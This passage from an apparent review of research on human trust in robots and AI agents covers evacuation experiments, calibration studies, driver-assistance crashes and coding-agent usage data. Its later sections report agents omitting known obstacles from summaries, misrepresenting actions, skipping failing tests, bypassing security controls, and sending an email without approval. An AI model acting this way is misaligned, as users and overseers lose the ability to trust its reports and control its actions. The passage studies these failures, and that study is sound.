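The finding that all 26 participants followed the robot is less certain than it sounds. According to Ubergizmo (2016), a technology news site, 30 people took part. The researchers excluded two for unrelated reasons and another two stayed in the room, so 26 of 28 followed the robot. Only 13 of those 26 had seen it perform badly. If one person in five would refuse to follow such a robot, there would still be about a 5% chance that all 13 people in a group would follow it.

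The researchers tried other failures with another 16 people. For some, the robot stopped moving before it reached the conference room and an experimenter told them it had broken down. For others, during the fire it pointed to a dark room blocked by furniture. Robinette told R&D World that 37 of all 42 participants followed the robot, two waited beside it for instructions and three left by the marked exit. The five who didn't follow it were therefore all among these 16 people. The only method the researchers found to deter people from following the robot was to have it make errors during the emergency itself.

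In the main experiment, following the robot was not clearly a mistake, because the smoke was in the hallway participants had entered by. Even a person who had watched the robot circle the wrong room could reasonably prefer an unfamiliar exit to a smoky hallway. A comparison group with an illuminated arrow instead of a robot would have shown how much the robot itself mattered. The dark room is better evidence of overtrust because the robot's advice was visibly bad, but only some of the 16 saw that room.

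The researchers suggest that the robot became an authority figure whom people trusted under the time pressure of an emergency. The Christian Science Monitor's *Why do people trust robot rescuers more than humans?* lists other explanations the researchers considered. Participants may have known that they were in no real danger, followed the robot out of politeness or believed that they had to follow it to complete the experiment. As students, they may also trust technology more than most people do. *Conventions and research challenges in considering trust with socially assistive robots* cites a study in which people followed a robot partly because they were enthusiastic about taking part in an experiment. When such motives are strong, following the robot is poor evidence that people trust it.

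### The same choice in a virtual maze

*Effect of Robot Performance on Human–Robot Trust in Time-Critical Situations* (Robinette, Howard and Wagner, 2017) reports a different result in an online experiment with 235 people. Participants chose whether to use a robot guide in a virtual maze, then chose again before a second maze. A good robot led them to the exit within 30 seconds, while a bad one took about 90 seconds or stopped in a corner with no exit in sight. In one version, slow participants could lose part or all of a $1 bonus. In the other, the maze was a building in an emergency, and participants "survived" only if they got out within 60 seconds. The table shows how many of those who used the robot in the first maze chose it again.

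| What was at stake | Chose it again after good guidance | Chose it again after bad guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Bonus | 83% | 70% |
| "Survival" | 97% | About 50% |

People may repeatedly rely on a robot that has failed without trusting it. In the bonus version, most people kept a robot that had guided them badly, although only 40% of those it had guided badly said they trusted it. In the emergency version, about half gave it up after one failure. Among those who kept it, the most common reason was curiosity, given by 13 people. Eight thought the robot did better than they would alone, and six thought it would do better next time.

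The virtual emergency differed from the staged fire in several ways. Participants made their choice before the clock started, and the researchers had told them that about half of people survived without a robot. The robot had also failed at the same task it would do next, whereas in the real building it had only failed to find a meeting room.

Pilot tests for the mazes also showed that people do not always notice when a robot fails. Some participants followed a robot for more than 15 minutes while it searched everywhere except where the exit was. Others did not understand that a robot stuck against a wall had failed. The researchers dropped these behaviours and kept only failures that people would notice. The mazes may therefore overstate how quickly people lose trust in a robot whose errors are subtle.

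Few researchers have run comparable tests in real buildings. In *Robot-Guided Evacuation as a Paradigm for Human-Robot Interaction Research*, Wagner (2021) knew of only one evacuation experiment with a physical robot outside Wagner's group. About 12% of evacuees followed that robot. The experiment's design was too different for it to count as a failed replication, but it shows that people don't follow every robot in an evacuation.

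Wagner argues that physical experiments must support the results of simulations, because people under threat behave differently. Because staged fires are difficult to run, the group was developing a virtual-reality system, described in *Using Virtual Reality to Simulate Human-Robot Emergency Evacuation Scenarios* (2022). The group also acknowledges in that paper that the earlier experiments left many factors unexplored. One factor the group has tested in simulation is explanation. Nayyar, Zoloty and colleagues (2020) found in *Exploring the Effect of Explanations during Robot-Guided Emergency Evacuation* that people were more likely to follow a robot away from the crowd if it explained its directions.

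### Random advice about whom to kill

In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024) generated a robot's advice at random so that it would be worthless. In a simulated drone mission, participants saw eight images, each shown for 650 milliseconds with a symbol that marked enemies or civilians. One image then reappeared without its symbol. Participants said which symbol it had carried and how confident they were, and the robot agreed or disagreed. Participants then gave a final answer and decided whether to fire a missile.

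Participants did this 12 times and never learned whether they or the robot had been right. The robot had told them that it could make mistakes and that the decisions were theirs.

| | Laboratory, 135 people | Online, 423 people |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy before the robot's advice | 72% | 65% |
| Answers reversed when the robot disagreed | 58% | 67% |
| Accuracy after the robot disagreed | 54% | 41% |

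Participants also reversed about two-thirds of their decisions to fire or hold back when the robot disagreed. Their confidence rose by about 16 points out of 100 when it agreed, although neither its agreement nor its disagreement carried any useful information.

When a person and a robot disagree on a question with two possible answers, one of them must be right, so it is rational for the person to switch if the robot is more likely to be right. Online participants rated the robot's ability at the task 3.8 out of 5 and their own 2.9. In both experiments, people who switched had been less confident in their first answer than people who kept it. Their decisions therefore made sense given what they believed about the robot, but that belief was mistaken, and they had little evidence for it beyond the robot's description of itself.

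Holbrook and colleagues point out that participants could have inferred from the frequent disagreements that the robot was faulty. That would have been difficult. If a person is right with probability $a$ and the robot is independently right with probability $r$, they agree with probability

$$ar+(1-a)(1-r).$$

A person who is right 72% of the time will agree with a robot that answers at random in 50% of trials and with a 90% accurate robot in about 68%, or about six and eight times in 12 trials. But the participants didn't know how accurate they were, and their average confidence was only about 55 out of 100. If that is roughly how often they thought they were right, they should have expected to agree with even a 90% accurate robot in only 54% of trials, so six disagreements out of 12 would not have looked suspicious.

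People seem more sceptical when a machine gives moral advice. *Robots in the moral loop*, a military field study, reports that participants often doubted that a computer could judge right and wrong, and that none of those with a robot adviser described following it blindly. But this evidence comes from what participants wrote about their reasoning, and Holbrook's participants might also have denied following the robot blindly.

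### An incompetent but attentive robot dog

*Cognitive Trust in HRI* (Manor, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which some participants saw for themselves that a robot was bad at its job. Eighty students each took turns with a robotic dog to search an outdoor area for cubes with symbols that would decode a message. A hidden researcher controlled the dog, which either found useful cubes or mostly failed to. It also either kept its distance or followed the participant around, dancing when they found a useful cube and hanging its head when they didn't.

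The pair then worked on nine pattern puzzles. The dog indicated an answer to each before the participant chose, and five of its answers were wrong. The researchers had warned participants that the dog was still in training, but did not tell them which answers were right.

In interviews, 68% of the people with the attentive but incompetent dog expressed high trust in its abilities. That was about the same as for the two competent dogs (68% and 72%) and far more than for the incompetent dog that ignored people (30%). The groups were small. Only 76 of the 80 participants discussed this kind of trust, and the percentages are consistent with 68% being 13 of 19 people. A trust questionnaire showed the same pattern, with strong statistical support. The evidence on behaviour is weaker. After a bad search, people copied more wrong answers from the attentive dog than from the inattentive one, but the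 difference was only borderline significant (p = 0.05).

Participants had noticed the failures. They rated the incompetent dogs' competence at 5.5 out of 9 on average, compared with 7.0 for the competent ones. Those who trusted the attentive dog despite its record gave mostly social reasons. Some felt they could count on it, and some excused its mistakes because they themselves made mistakes too. Others took its responsiveness as a sign of sophisticated technology.

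People also overtrusted the competent dogs. Those who had seen a dog search well for cubes copied its wrong answers to pattern puzzles about as often as people with the attentive, incompetent dog did, even though finding cubes is no evidence of skill at pattern puzzles. Brooks warned against inferring one ability from another in this way.

### Learning to correct a stated confidence

Participants in *Learning to Trust* (Li and Steyvers, 2026), unlike Holbrook's, found out after every decision whether they had been right. The 200 participants watched coloured dots for one second, then saw an AI system's answer about which colour had the most dots, along with its stated confidence. They judged whether the answer was correct. Each colour had the same number of dots, so only the stated confidence could help them. Each person had 50 trials and earned a cent for every correct judgement.

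The AI system was right half the time for all participants, but its confidence differed between four groups. For example, the overconfident system's confidence was usually about 88% when it was right and 50% when it was wrong, so the best rule was to accept its answers only when its confidence was above roughly 75%.

| Stated confidence | Accuracy in first 10 trials | Accuracy in last 10 trials |
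|---|---|---|
| Standard | 62% | 86% |
| Overconfident | 55% | 87% |
| Underconfident | 62% | 88% |
| Reversed (lower when right) | 42% | 69% |

The reversed signal was the hardest to learn. In the group that received it, 44% of people were still at or below 60% accuracy over the last 20 trials, compared with fewer than 15% in each of the other groups.

Li and Steyvers describe the learning with a formula that converts the system's stated confidence $c$ into the person's belief $v$ that it is right:

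$$\log\frac{v}{1-v}=b+w\log\frac{c}{1-c}.$$

Here $b$ is the person's baseline trust and $w$ is their sensitivity to the stated confidence. Someone who believes exactly the stated confidence has $b=0$ and $w=1$. People began with a $b$ of about 0.6, so when the system stated 50%, they believed it had a 65% chance of being right. After each outcome, the model changes $b$ and $w$ in proportion to the difference between the outcome and the belief. By the last trial, $b$ had fallen to −1.9 in the overconfident group, so when the system stated 50%, people in that group believed it had a 13% chance of being right.

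To use the reversed signal correctly, people had to make $w$ negative, and those who succeeded reached an average of −2.15. For those who failed, $w$ ended close to zero, meaning they had stopped being misled by the reported confidence but made no use of it. With quick feedback, more than half of this group learned to treat higher confidence as a bad sign, which Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez assumed a rational person never does.

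These signals were much more informative than real ones usually are. The confidence for right and wrong answers barely overlapped, and the settings imply an AUROC above 0.99. Kaddour's judges, which estimated the success of coding agents, had AUROCs of 0.51 to 0.64 in the main tests. Li and Steyvers therefore show that people can correct for poor calibration when discrimination is nearly perfect. If a signal discriminates poorly, practice can at best teach people to ignore it. Li and Steyvers acknowledge that learning would probably be harder with delayed feedback or none.

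### Confidence in words

Language models often express confidence in words instead of numbers. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers et al., 2024) distinguishes two ways this can lose information. The *calibration gap* is the difference in reliability between a model's internal confidence and people's confidence in its answers. The *discrimination gap* is the difference in how well these two kinds of confidence separate right answers from wrong ones. If a model writes "it's definitely" before strong and weak answers alike, readers can't tell them apart, even if the model's internal probabilities distinguish them.

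Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025), in *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, tested how people respond to phrases such as "I think it's...". For each of French, German and Japanese, they recruited 45 bilingual people, who did half of the task in that language and half in English. Participants saw a hard geography question and only the opening words of a model's reply, then chose whether to rely on the reply or look up the answer. On average, they relied on about 65% of replies that began with confident wording.

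The researchers estimated the danger by multiplying this reliance rate by the share of strongly worded answers that were wrong on a separate set of exam questions. The models were GPT-4o and two versions of Llama 3.1, all from 2024.

| | English | French | German | Japanese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reliance on strong wording | 66% | 55% | 62% | 79% |
| Strongly worded answers that were wrong, GPT-4o | 11% | 16% | 15% | 15% |
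| Strongly worded answers that were wrong, Llama 3.1 8B | 38% | 63% | 77% | 70% |
| Estimated reliance on wrong answers, GPT-4o | 7% | 9% | 10% | 12% |
| Estimated reliance on wrong answers, Llama 3.1 8B | 25% | 34% | 48% | 55% |

Whether a reliance rate of about 65% is too high depends on the model and on how much harm an error does. If a wrong answer does as much harm as a right one does good, and looking the answer up gains nothing, people should rely on answers that are more than 50% likely to be correct. A German speaker should then rely on all of GPT-4o's strongly worded answers and none of the small Llama model's. Participants could not make this distinction because either model can use the same words.

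The effect of hedged wording also depends on the language. In Japanese, 59% of GPT-4o's expressions of confidence were weak ones such as "I think", far more than in English. But the bilingual participants were more willing to rely on hedged replies in Japanese than in English, presumably because hedging is normal in Japanese and so signals less doubt. Rathi and colleagues conclude that the extra hedging doesn't protect Japanese speakers from overtrust. Their estimates don't fully establish this, because they cover only strongly worded answers and don't account for how often a model uses strong wording in each language.

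### Telling people about a model's limitations

A designer could also warn people about a system's weaknesses before they use it. Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*, tried this with 418 people in the UK, who rated an AI system's predictions about 15 photographs of skin lesions. Each photograph came with a score for the likelihood of melanoma, a score for the prediction's reliability and a map of the areas that most influenced the prediction. Beforehand, one group saw no example predictions, and three others saw confident examples, unconfident examples or one of each. A fifth group saw one of each and learned that rotating, blurring or brightening a photograph could change the prediction substantially.

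Only the warning about limitations had a reliable effect compared with seeing no examples. It reliably changed ratings of individual predictions, but not answers to a general questionnaire about trust in the system. The warning describes a general weakness but doesn't identify the photographs on which the system will fail, so it could lower trust in right and wrong predictions alike.

Ventura and colleagues also expected calibration to improve with experience and found no evidence that it did. However, their participants never found out which lesions were malignant and could learn only from the scores on the screen, whereas Li and Steyvers's participants had 50 correct answers to learn from.

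The researchers conclude that the particular photographs people saw mattered more than the introduction. The set of photographs explained about 31% of the variation in how far on-task trust ratings were from the system's measured performance. Part of this effect comes from how the error is calculated. If everyone rated their trust at 70% regardless of what they saw, the error would be zero for a set on which the system was 70% accurate and 20 points for a set on which it was 50% accurate. The set explained only about 6% of the variation in the ratings themselves.

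### Explanations for the difference

Differences in feedback explain much of the apparent conflict. Holbrook's participants weren't given the correct answers, so they could compare the random robot's answers only with their own uncertain ones. With the correct answers, they could have quickly found that the robot was unreliable, since a 90% accurate robot would get six or fewer of 12 trials right in only about one of every 2,000 sets. However, none of these experiments gave feedback to one group and withheld it from another, so the comparison is between different tasks. The staged fire also shows that feedback on one task may have little effect on people's decisions in another.

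Time pressure is less convincing as a general explanation of overtrust. Holbrook's participants could study the final image for as long as they liked, and people copied the robot dog's wrong answers without any emergency. Time pressure may still explain the staged fire result, as the researchers proposed, but testing this would require a group that could take as long as it wanted to decide.

The effects of social cues varied widely between experiments. In Holbrook's laboratory, people followed a physically present robot no more often than its image on a screen. Online, people reversed 68% of their answers on the advice of a talking humanoid, 69% on the advice of a talking machine with no human features, and 65% when the same machine gave its advice only as text. A friendly manner can't be the main reason people follow a robot if text alone is almost as persuasive. The dog's attentiveness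 mattered more, perhaps because people could weigh it against a poor record.

People can also rely on a robot for social reasons, without trusting it. In a brick-collecting game described in *Perception is Only Real When Shared*, a humanoid robot pointed to a hidden brick while a brick of the highest possible value was in plain view. People chose the hidden brick in about 30% of cases. The researchers attribute this to overtrust but acknowledge that people may have been trying to be kind to the robot.

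People may also accept bad advice because checking it is hard. Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, gave people puzzles together with an AI system's answers, of which 60% were correct. On verbal logic questions from a law-school admission test, the results were as follows:

| What people saw | Right AI answers accepted | Wrong AI answers corrected | Overall accuracy |
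|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 63% | 28% | 49% |
| Answer and probabilities | 55% | 35% | 47% |
| Answer and expert's explanation | 68% | 36% | 56% |
| Answer and AI-written explanation | 89% | 48% | 73% |

People who saw only the system's answer would have scored higher, at 60%, if they had always copied it. They rejected too many right answers and accepted too many wrong ones, so making them more or less trusting overall would not have solved both problems. The AI-written explanation reduced both errors, although people still missed more than half of the system's mistakes.

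AI-written explanations gave no such benefit on visual pattern puzzles. People with these explanations corrected only 16% of the wrong answers, and in a separate study of 27 people the explanations raised confidence but not accuracy. This is possibly because a reader can check a verbal argument line by line, while checking a claim about a visual pattern means solving much of the puzzle again. Cohen and colleagues did not measure effort, and different AI models wrote the two sets of explanations, so the difference could also come from writing quality.

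Checking can also require people to give something up. In a hypothetical scenario in *The Development of Overtrust*, a robot feeds the participant's cat while they are on holiday. They can call home to check that it has worked, but would then miss a jungle trip. After several successful feedings the robot fails, and the researchers count anyone who skips the check at that point as overtrusting it. But if the trip is worth 1 and the cat's death would be a loss of 500, the call is worthwhile only when the chance of a failure it could put right is above 0.2%. Someone who correctly judged the chance to be lower would also skip the call, even though the cat would sometimes die as a result.

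## Observations and surveys of people using deployed systems

People who use a system on the road or at work have months to form habits, and they face the consequences when it fails. Researchers can therefore observe how trust changes over time and when the stakes are real, which they could not do with the staged fires and card games. But they do not assign these users a system or a task at random. If experienced users supervise an agent less, for example, experience may have made them more trusting, or the people who never trusted it may have stopped using it.

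### Driver assistance outside its stated limits

Car makers describe the competence of a driver-assistance system by its *operational design domain*, the conditions in which they designed it to work, such as the type of road, the weather, the time of day and the presence of lane markings. The domain is a simple competency report that doesn't include the system's probability of success. The manufacturer fixes it before the car is sold, so unless the software checks, the driver has to notice when the car leaves the domain.

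Tesla's Autopilot controls speed and steering while the driver watches the road. In the owner's manual, Tesla reserved the steering function, Autosteer, for fully attentive drivers on controlled-access highways, which have ramps and no cross traffic. But the software let drivers switch it on elsewhere. In two Florida crashes, near Williston in 2016 and in Delray Beach in 2019, cars on Autopilot drove under trucks crossing the highway, and both drivers died. The US National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents but can't regulate, found that both drivers had relied on Autopilot too much. After the first crash, it recommended that manufacturers make such systems work only in the conditions they were designed for.

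The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) opened an investigation in August 2021 after a series of crashes at scenes with emergency vehicles. In June 2022 it described 106 crashes that it had examined more closely. In about half, the driver had not responded adequately to the road. In about a quarter, the main factor seemed to be use of the system in conditions for which the manual warned of limitations, such as cross traffic, rain, snow or ice.

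NHTSA closed the investigation in April 2024 after linking 467 crashes to three patterns, including striking an obstacle ahead and sliding off a slippery road. Foreseeable misuse by drivers appeared to play a role in at least 13 fatal crashes. In 59 crashes, the hazard was visible for at least five seconds, long enough for most attentive drivers to brake or steer.

These records are good evidence that people used Autopilot beyond its stated limits and paid too little attention, but they can't show how much either raised the risk. If a quarter of all Autopilot driving took place outside the domain and leaving it made no difference to risk, a quarter of the crashes would still happen there. The crash count is also incomplete because, according to NHTSA, Tesla mostly learns of a crash when an airbag or similar device fires, and airbags deploy in only about 18% of crashes reported to the police.

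In December 2023 Tesla recalled about two million cars, nearly all it had sold in the United States, because Autopilot's controls might not be enough to prevent misuse. A software update made the warnings more prominent, added checks when drivers used Autosteer off controlled-access highways, and suspended the feature for drivers who repeatedly ignored warnings, but it did not confine Autosteer to the conditions it was designed for.

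When NHTSA closed its first investigation, it opened another into whether the remedy was adequate. Some updated cars had crashed, and owners had to opt in to part of the update and could easily reverse it. In a letter to Tesla in May 2024, NHTSA counted 20 crashes of updated cars. These crashes show that the update did not eliminate the problem, but we can't tell whether it helped without knowing how far the cars were driven. If Tesla had updated a random half of the cars a month before the rest, the difference in crash rates would have been much better evidence.

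In October 2025 NHTSA opened a separate investigation of about 2.9 million Teslas with Full Self-Driving, a system designed to do more that also needs supervision, after reports that cars had run red lights or driven against traffic. If the software chose those manoeuvres on roads where Tesla intended it to work, they were failures of competence within the stated limits, and a better check on where people use the system would not have prevented them.

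### How drivers change with use

In 2022, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by US insurers, surveyed about 600 regular users of three driver-assistance systems. It found that 53% of General Motors' Super Cruise users, 42% of Autopilot users and 12% of Nissan's ProPILOT Assist users were comfortable treating their cars as self-driving, though none of the systems was designed for that. The systems may have encouraged different beliefs, but their buyers also differed, so the survey can't show how much of the gap was due to the systems.

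An earlier IIHS survey came closer to isolating the effect of a system's name. It gave about 2,000 drivers the names of driver-assistance systems without the makers. For "Autopilot", 48% thought it would be safe to take their hands off the wheel, compared with 33% or fewer for each of the other four names. The name alone can therefore suggest more competence than the manual describes, although the survey did not measure what drivers did in a car.

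Two small field studies measured behaviour. In the first, ten drivers used a Volvo with the Pilot Assist system for a month. By the end, they were more than twice as likely as at the start to show signs of disengagement, such as looking at a phone. The study compared the same drivers over time, so differences between buyers can't explain the change, but it had no comparison group that drove the same roads for a month without the system.

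In the second study, 14 people drove more than 12,000 miles with Autopilot and set off 3,858 warnings to pay attention. They usually responded within about three seconds, often by nudging the wheel, and escalated warnings became much less frequent over four weeks. The drivers may have become more attentive or learned how much inattention the system allowed. IIHS concluded that the warnings changed behaviour but that better safeguards were needed to get drivers to pay attention. Nudging the wheel is a weak measure of supervision, as is clicking "approve", because people can do either without paying attention.

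### Approval and interruption of a coding agent

Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, asks by default before it runs a command or changes a file, but users can let it proceed without asking. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice*, published in February 2026, reports that new users automatically approved everything in about 20% of sessions, a figure also given in The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*. Among users with about 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. Yet experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with about 5% for new users.

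The two trends are compatible. Users who approve each step seldom need to interrupt because they can reject a bad one. Once they stop approving steps, they have to interrupt if something goes wrong. More interruptions may therefore mean only that users are supervising in a different way. Users also often interrupt for reasons unrelated to distrust. Darwin AI's *How much freedom do we give AI agents?* reports that 32% of interruptions supplied missing technical context, 17% came when the agent seemed slow or stuck, and 7% came when the user had enough help to continue alone.

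Anthropic describes the rise in automatic approval as a steady accumulation of trust, but notes that some users may be changing a default that never suited them. The rate could also rise because cautious users leave. Suppose that 20 of 100 new users always approve automatically and the other 80 never do. If 50 of those 80 stop using the agent, the share of remaining users who approve automatically doubles to 40%, although nobody has changed their behaviour. Following the same people over time would avoid this effect, and giving a random half of new users the opposite default would test the explanation about defaults.

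Fatigue is another possible explanation, besides trust. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes "approval fatigue", in which people click "approve" so often that they stop paying close attention. Someone in this state who approves every step supervises no better than someone who has turned the prompts off, but looks like a careful user in the usage data. Nearly all the prompts concern harmless actions, so they have the same weakness as Parasuraman and Riley's alarms.

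A deployed agent's requests for help are a form of self-assessment. According to the software company Cosmic, Claude Code stopped to ask in 16.4% of turns on the most complex goals, while users interrupted it in 7.1%. The most common reason for stopping was to offer a choice between approaches (35% of stops), and 13% of stops were to clarify a vague request. Many of these questions are about what the user wants, which an estimate of the chance of success would not reveal. The figures don't cover whether the work would have failed without the question, so they can't show that the agent stops at the right moments.

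Automatic approval may be reasonable for work that is easy to undo, but the usage data don't include outcomes, so they can't show whether it is. Anthropic still concludes that people give its models less freedom than the models could handle. Part of its argument is that even Claude Code turns at the 99.9th percentile of length lasted only about 45 minutes, far less than Claude Opus 4.5's 50% time horizon on METR's tests. But a time horizon doesn't measure how long an agent runs, so the comparison is weak evidence that people trust the models too little.

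People also seem to oversee agents less on harder work. In Anthropic's data from other companies' agents, people were involved in about 67% of actions on complex goals and 87% on simple ones, according to TechRadar's *Anthropic claims half of its AI agent tool calls are to do with software engineering*. This difference could reflect misplaced trust, or just the number of steps, since no one can approve several hundred steps individually. Anthropic could see these actions only one at a time, so it could not tell whether a person later reviewed the whole result.

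### Success rates inside OpenAI

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), a November report on the company's own research, includes estimates of how often agents succeed at the work people give them, which the Anthropic data lack. In the report, success varies widely between tasks. The table combines its figures with those in TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*.

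| Work given to the agent | Estimated success rate |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Communication | 69% |
| Analysis | 58% |
| Building research infrastructure | 43% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Writing code for systems that serve models | 25% |

A researcher who knew only the agent's overall rate would overtrust it with serving code and undertrust it with monitoring. The separate rates are a competency report based on outcomes, and they have some of the functional specificity that Lee and See wanted trust to have, although each row still averages over many different jobs.

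For tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the success rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas de investigación* (2026) reports OpenAI's warning that researchers may also have changed what they delegate. In a hypothetical office that delegates equal amounts of monitoring and serving code, the table's rates give 52% success. If the staff learn to make monitoring 80% of what they delegate, the rate rises to 68% even though the agent has not improved, which would be a sign that they are relying on it better.

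The success rates are estimates. According to OpenAI's September report, which has the same main title, an automated classifier judged whether tasks had succeeded, and the analysis excluded cases with uncertain outcomes. If, for example, 20 tasks in 100 have uncertain outcomes and 46% of the rest succeed, the true rate could be anywhere from 37% to 57%. The uncertain cases may also be the ones whose results are hardest for a person to check.

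A success also does not always mean that the agent could have worked alone. Over the six months before the September report, people had intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours. Some of these tasks would have failed without intervention, so a manager who left the agent unattended because of its success rate would be overtrusting it. In the November figures for unaided work, which are closer to what that manager needs, the October success rate for tasks of this length was 35%.

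According to *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the length of task that OpenAI's agents could complete with 80% success grew much more slowly from June to October than projected from benchmarks. Even so, in an internal poll, 27 of 28 researchers preferred the newest internal model to a mid-career engineer helped by a model from 2024. A person can reasonably prefer an agent that often fails if they notice the failures, but OpenAI's researchers also report that work that looks finished can need substantial correction.

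### Reports that leave out an obstacle

People who delegate long tasks often learn what happened from the agent's closing summary. In November 2026 OpenAI tested how honestly its new models, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, write such summaries. Zvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* quotes results showing that the models did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but were more likely to omit known obstacles when reporting their work. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* attributes the increase to two tests in which the models more often failed to mention something that had blocked them, such as a missing file. Extra instructions in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, substantially reduced the omissions.

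Such a summary can mislead the user even if every sentence in it is true. Suppose an agent has to compare sales in four regions, can't open one region's file and delivers a tidy comparison of the other three. If the user doesn't notice the gap, they will rely on the result more than they should. The agent can prevent this by reporting that it couldn't open the file, which doesn't require an estimate of its own competence.

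OpenAI ran these tests before release, so they can't establish how often users encounter such omissions or whether users would catch them. They support a firmer conclusion about cause than usage data do, because OpenAI could compare models on the same tasks. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) calls the behaviour "blocker deception", but an omission has the same effect on the reader whatever caused it.

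### Actions the user did not authorise

An agent can also do its work well and still do something its user would have forbidden. Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026), in *Babysitting AI Agents*, collected complaints about how agents carry out delegated work. They excluded cases in which the agent lacked the ability, such as failing to solve a coding problem. A language model extracted 6,623 failures from 163,487 posts in eight Reddit communities, and the researchers sorted the failures into seven groups.

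| Group | Share of instances | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Poor use of time and resources | 29.0% | Runs on without making progress |
| Not following instructions or plans | 26.8% | Departs from a plan the user approved |
| Misrepresentation | 17.3% | Reports an action it never took |
| Overstepping or misjudging its authority | 15.7% | Takes a drastic step without asking |
| Poor social conduct | 6.8% | Expresses unwarranted certainty |
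| Exposure of information | 2.5% | Reveals customers' names |
| Passing a check but missing its purpose | 1.9% | Skips failing tests to make them "pass" |

A calibrated estimate of the chance of success would help little with several of these. An agent might correctly report a 95% chance of fixing a bug, then fix it but also delete a folder the user wanted to keep. The report would cover the deletion only if the competency standard included respect for the user's limits. Israelsen and colleagues describe this problem of coverage.

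The shares of Reddit posts show what people post about, which may differ from what they experience. Mittal and colleagues therefore gave each of 73 frequent agent users short scenarios covering five kinds of failure. Thirteen of 17 people said they had encountered an agent that expressed too much certainty, while only five of 17 said they had seen one bypass a security control. The rate at which people reported experiencing each kind of failure was unrelated to its share of the Reddit posts. But people can only report failures they noticed, so the figure for bypassed security controls may be an underestimate.

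Participants tended to rate more serious failures as harder to notice, with a rank correlation of −0.61 across the 23 kinds. These ratings are impressions, and the study did not test what participants actually notice. Participants who had experienced a failure rated it 0.6 points less serious on a five-point scale than those who only thought it plausible, and were 0.87 points more willing to delegate again. They may have found practical remedies (one participant now reads the list of changed lines instead of trusting the agent's summary), or they may have grown used to failures that should still worry them. The study was also unlikely to include people who had stopped delegating after a bad experience.

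Pochampally, An and Chen (2026), in *Assistant or Actor?*, watched twenty computer science students face this problem for the first time. The students used a general-purpose agent, OpenClaw, for five tasks, including drafting and sending an email to a professor and checking which version of an assignment to submit. On a five-point scale, their trust in the agent averaged 3.10 for the email and at least 3.80 for every other task. Their wish to approve the agent's actions beforehand averaged 4.65 for the email and at most 2.85 for the other tasks.

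The researchers had designed the assignment check as the highest-stakes task, so the stakes alone don't explain the difference. In that task the agent only identified a file, which the student could look at before doing anything, whereas the email went to another person and could not be recalled. All 20 students mentioned that the agent had sent it without asking. Pochampally and colleagues call the feeling *delegation regret*, meaning regret that an agent acted beyond what the user would have authorised, even when the result was good.

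The students also rated the email as the least successful result, at 3.70 compared with 4.30 or more for the others, so quality may explain part of the lower trust. The task was to have the email sent, but one student who acknowledged telling the agent to send it still expected it to pause for review. An instruction to do a task evidently doesn't always include permission for the last, irreversible step, so an agent can overstep even when it follows the instruction exactly. The researchers say they can't isolate the cause of the lower trust because the email differed from the other tasks in several ways. The documents and email account were also artificial, so real stakes might produce stronger reactions.

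### What people want to delegate and what they do

Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues (2026), in *What to Delegate, What to Preserve*, asked 289 US adults about agents in nine areas of life. Each person rated one scenario per area, out of 45. They were more willing to hand over communication and travel than mental health, physical health or professional work. Many wanted an agent to carry out most of a task while a person kept the final decision. An agent that drafts every email but sends none without approval would satisfy both these respondents and the students who were alarmed about an email, though the two findings seem at odds.

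People were more willing to delegate if they trusted the agent more, had used AI for the task before or expected to save money. They were less willing if they expected to lose some personal fulfilment. Privacy concerns were not independently associated with willingness. These associations don't establish causes. Using AI for a task may make people more willing to delegate it, or willing people may be more likely to try it. Refusing to delegate in order to keep that fulfilment isn't undertrust. Someone who likes planning their own holidays may prefer to do it themselves even if an agent would certainly do it well.

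Stated preferences can also be a poor guide to behaviour. In *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work*, Ma, Koedinger and colleagues (2026) observed 20 professionals for 30 minutes each as they used a coding agent on a data-science problem from a real hiring process. Participants' stated willingness to delegate was only weakly related to how much they then left to the agent.

Participants had to predict which employees would leave a company, but the data didn't record who had left, as the task instructions mentioned. Without intervention, the agent invented a label from the other columns and then predicted it from those same columns, so its accuracy of about 90% or more was meaningless. Of the 15 participants who produced a trained model, 11 submitted one with this flaw.

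People who delegated more completed more of the task but were also more likely to submit invalid work. Experts more often broke the problem into parts and checked the agent's assumptions, but they finished less. People who trusted the agent more felt more confident and satisfied, but their work was rated no higher. The study had 20 participants, and the researchers did not assign their expertise or habits, so any causal explanation is a hypothesis, as Ma and colleagues say. The agent did not exceed its authority, but it failed at the task while appearing to succeed, and the accuracy it reported was the most persuasive reason to believe it had succeeded.
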